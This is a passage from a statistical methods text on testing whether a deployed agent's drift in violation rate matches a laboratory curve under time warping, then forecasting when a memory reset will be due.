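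A control expected to mismatch may still match, since two models can forget in the same way. Laboratory runs of the same agent can also be compared with one another, and these should match. If they often fail, the test is too strict or assumes too little noise.

Under a free warp, neither procedure can tell B from A, but the controls at least reveal that B's pass is worth very little.

### When a pass counts as evidence

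A test that finds no mismatch supports a match only if it would probably have detected a mismatch had there been one. In an example with real data, Dette and colleagues compared the average lengths of boys and girls over the first three years of life, using 37 monthly values for each. The p-value was 0.781, which gives no reason to doubt that the curves differ only by a shift. But a test unable to detect any other difference could also produce a p-value that high, so the p-value alone isn't enough to conclude that the curves match.

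The analyst should therefore choose the smallest mismatch that would matter before looking at the result. To estimate the test's power, the analyst adds that mismatch to the artificial deployments in step 3, refits as before and counts how often the test reports a problem. To detect a missing ceiling 90% of the time, as in deployment B, a fixed-stretch test needs about 200 invoices per check, while a test with a twofold bound and a free end needs nearly 5,000. An operator who tests 100 invoices a month with the twofold bound therefore learns very little about the ceiling from a pass.

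A confidence interval for the remaining distance is often more informative than a pass-or-fail result. Duy and Takeuchi's method produces one for the dynamic time warping distance. If the upper end of the interval lies below the smallest mismatch that matters, the data support a match. If the interval includes both zero and a serious mismatch, the test is inconclusive.

### Carrying the uncertainty into a forecast

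Operators usually want the warp so that they can use the rest of the laboratory curve to predict the deployment. The forecast for a future day t is x(h(t)), and an error in the warp produces a forecast error of roughly

x′(h(t)) × (error in h(t)).

A five-session error at session 20, where the laboratory curve rises by 0.011 per session, changes the forecast by about 0.055. At session 60, where the curve is nearly flat, the same error changes the forecast by less than 0.01.

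Dates are much less certain than levels on such a curve. The 15-day record with six checks gave a 95% interval for c of 2.3 to 4.1 when the heights were equal. The forecast violation rate for day 180 is then between 0.53 and 0.59. But if the operator plans to reset the agent's memory when the rate reaches 0.3, the forecast date ranges from day 32 to day 57. With unknown heights, the same record gave no upper limit for c, so the date has no upper limit either.

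The analyst can produce such intervals from the simulation's refitted warps. Each artificial pair has its own curve and warp, which together give one forecast. The spread of several hundred forecasts shows the effect of estimation error. The analyst also has to vary the future local rate, since the data determine the warp only up to the present. If deployment A has reached session 10 on day 30 and its rate may double or halve, it could be at any point from session 15 to session 30 on day 60, with a violation rate between 0.32 and 0.47.

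All these intervals assume that the two processes match. For deployment B, the best fixed stretch predicts 0.54 on day 270, which is below the 0.57 recorded on day 180. A warp with a twofold bound predicts 0.57 to 0.59, and the free warp predicts at most 0.60. If the straight line continues, the true value will be 0.86, far outside every interval based on the warp.

The false-match rates roughly indicate how likely this possibility is. An analyst who started at even odds and saw a pass under the twofold bound would put the chance of a match at about 70%. That leaves about a 30% chance that the laboratory curve can't forecast the deployment's drift. To allow for this, the operator could also extend the deployment's own recent trend and plan for whichever of the two forecasts reaches the reset level first.
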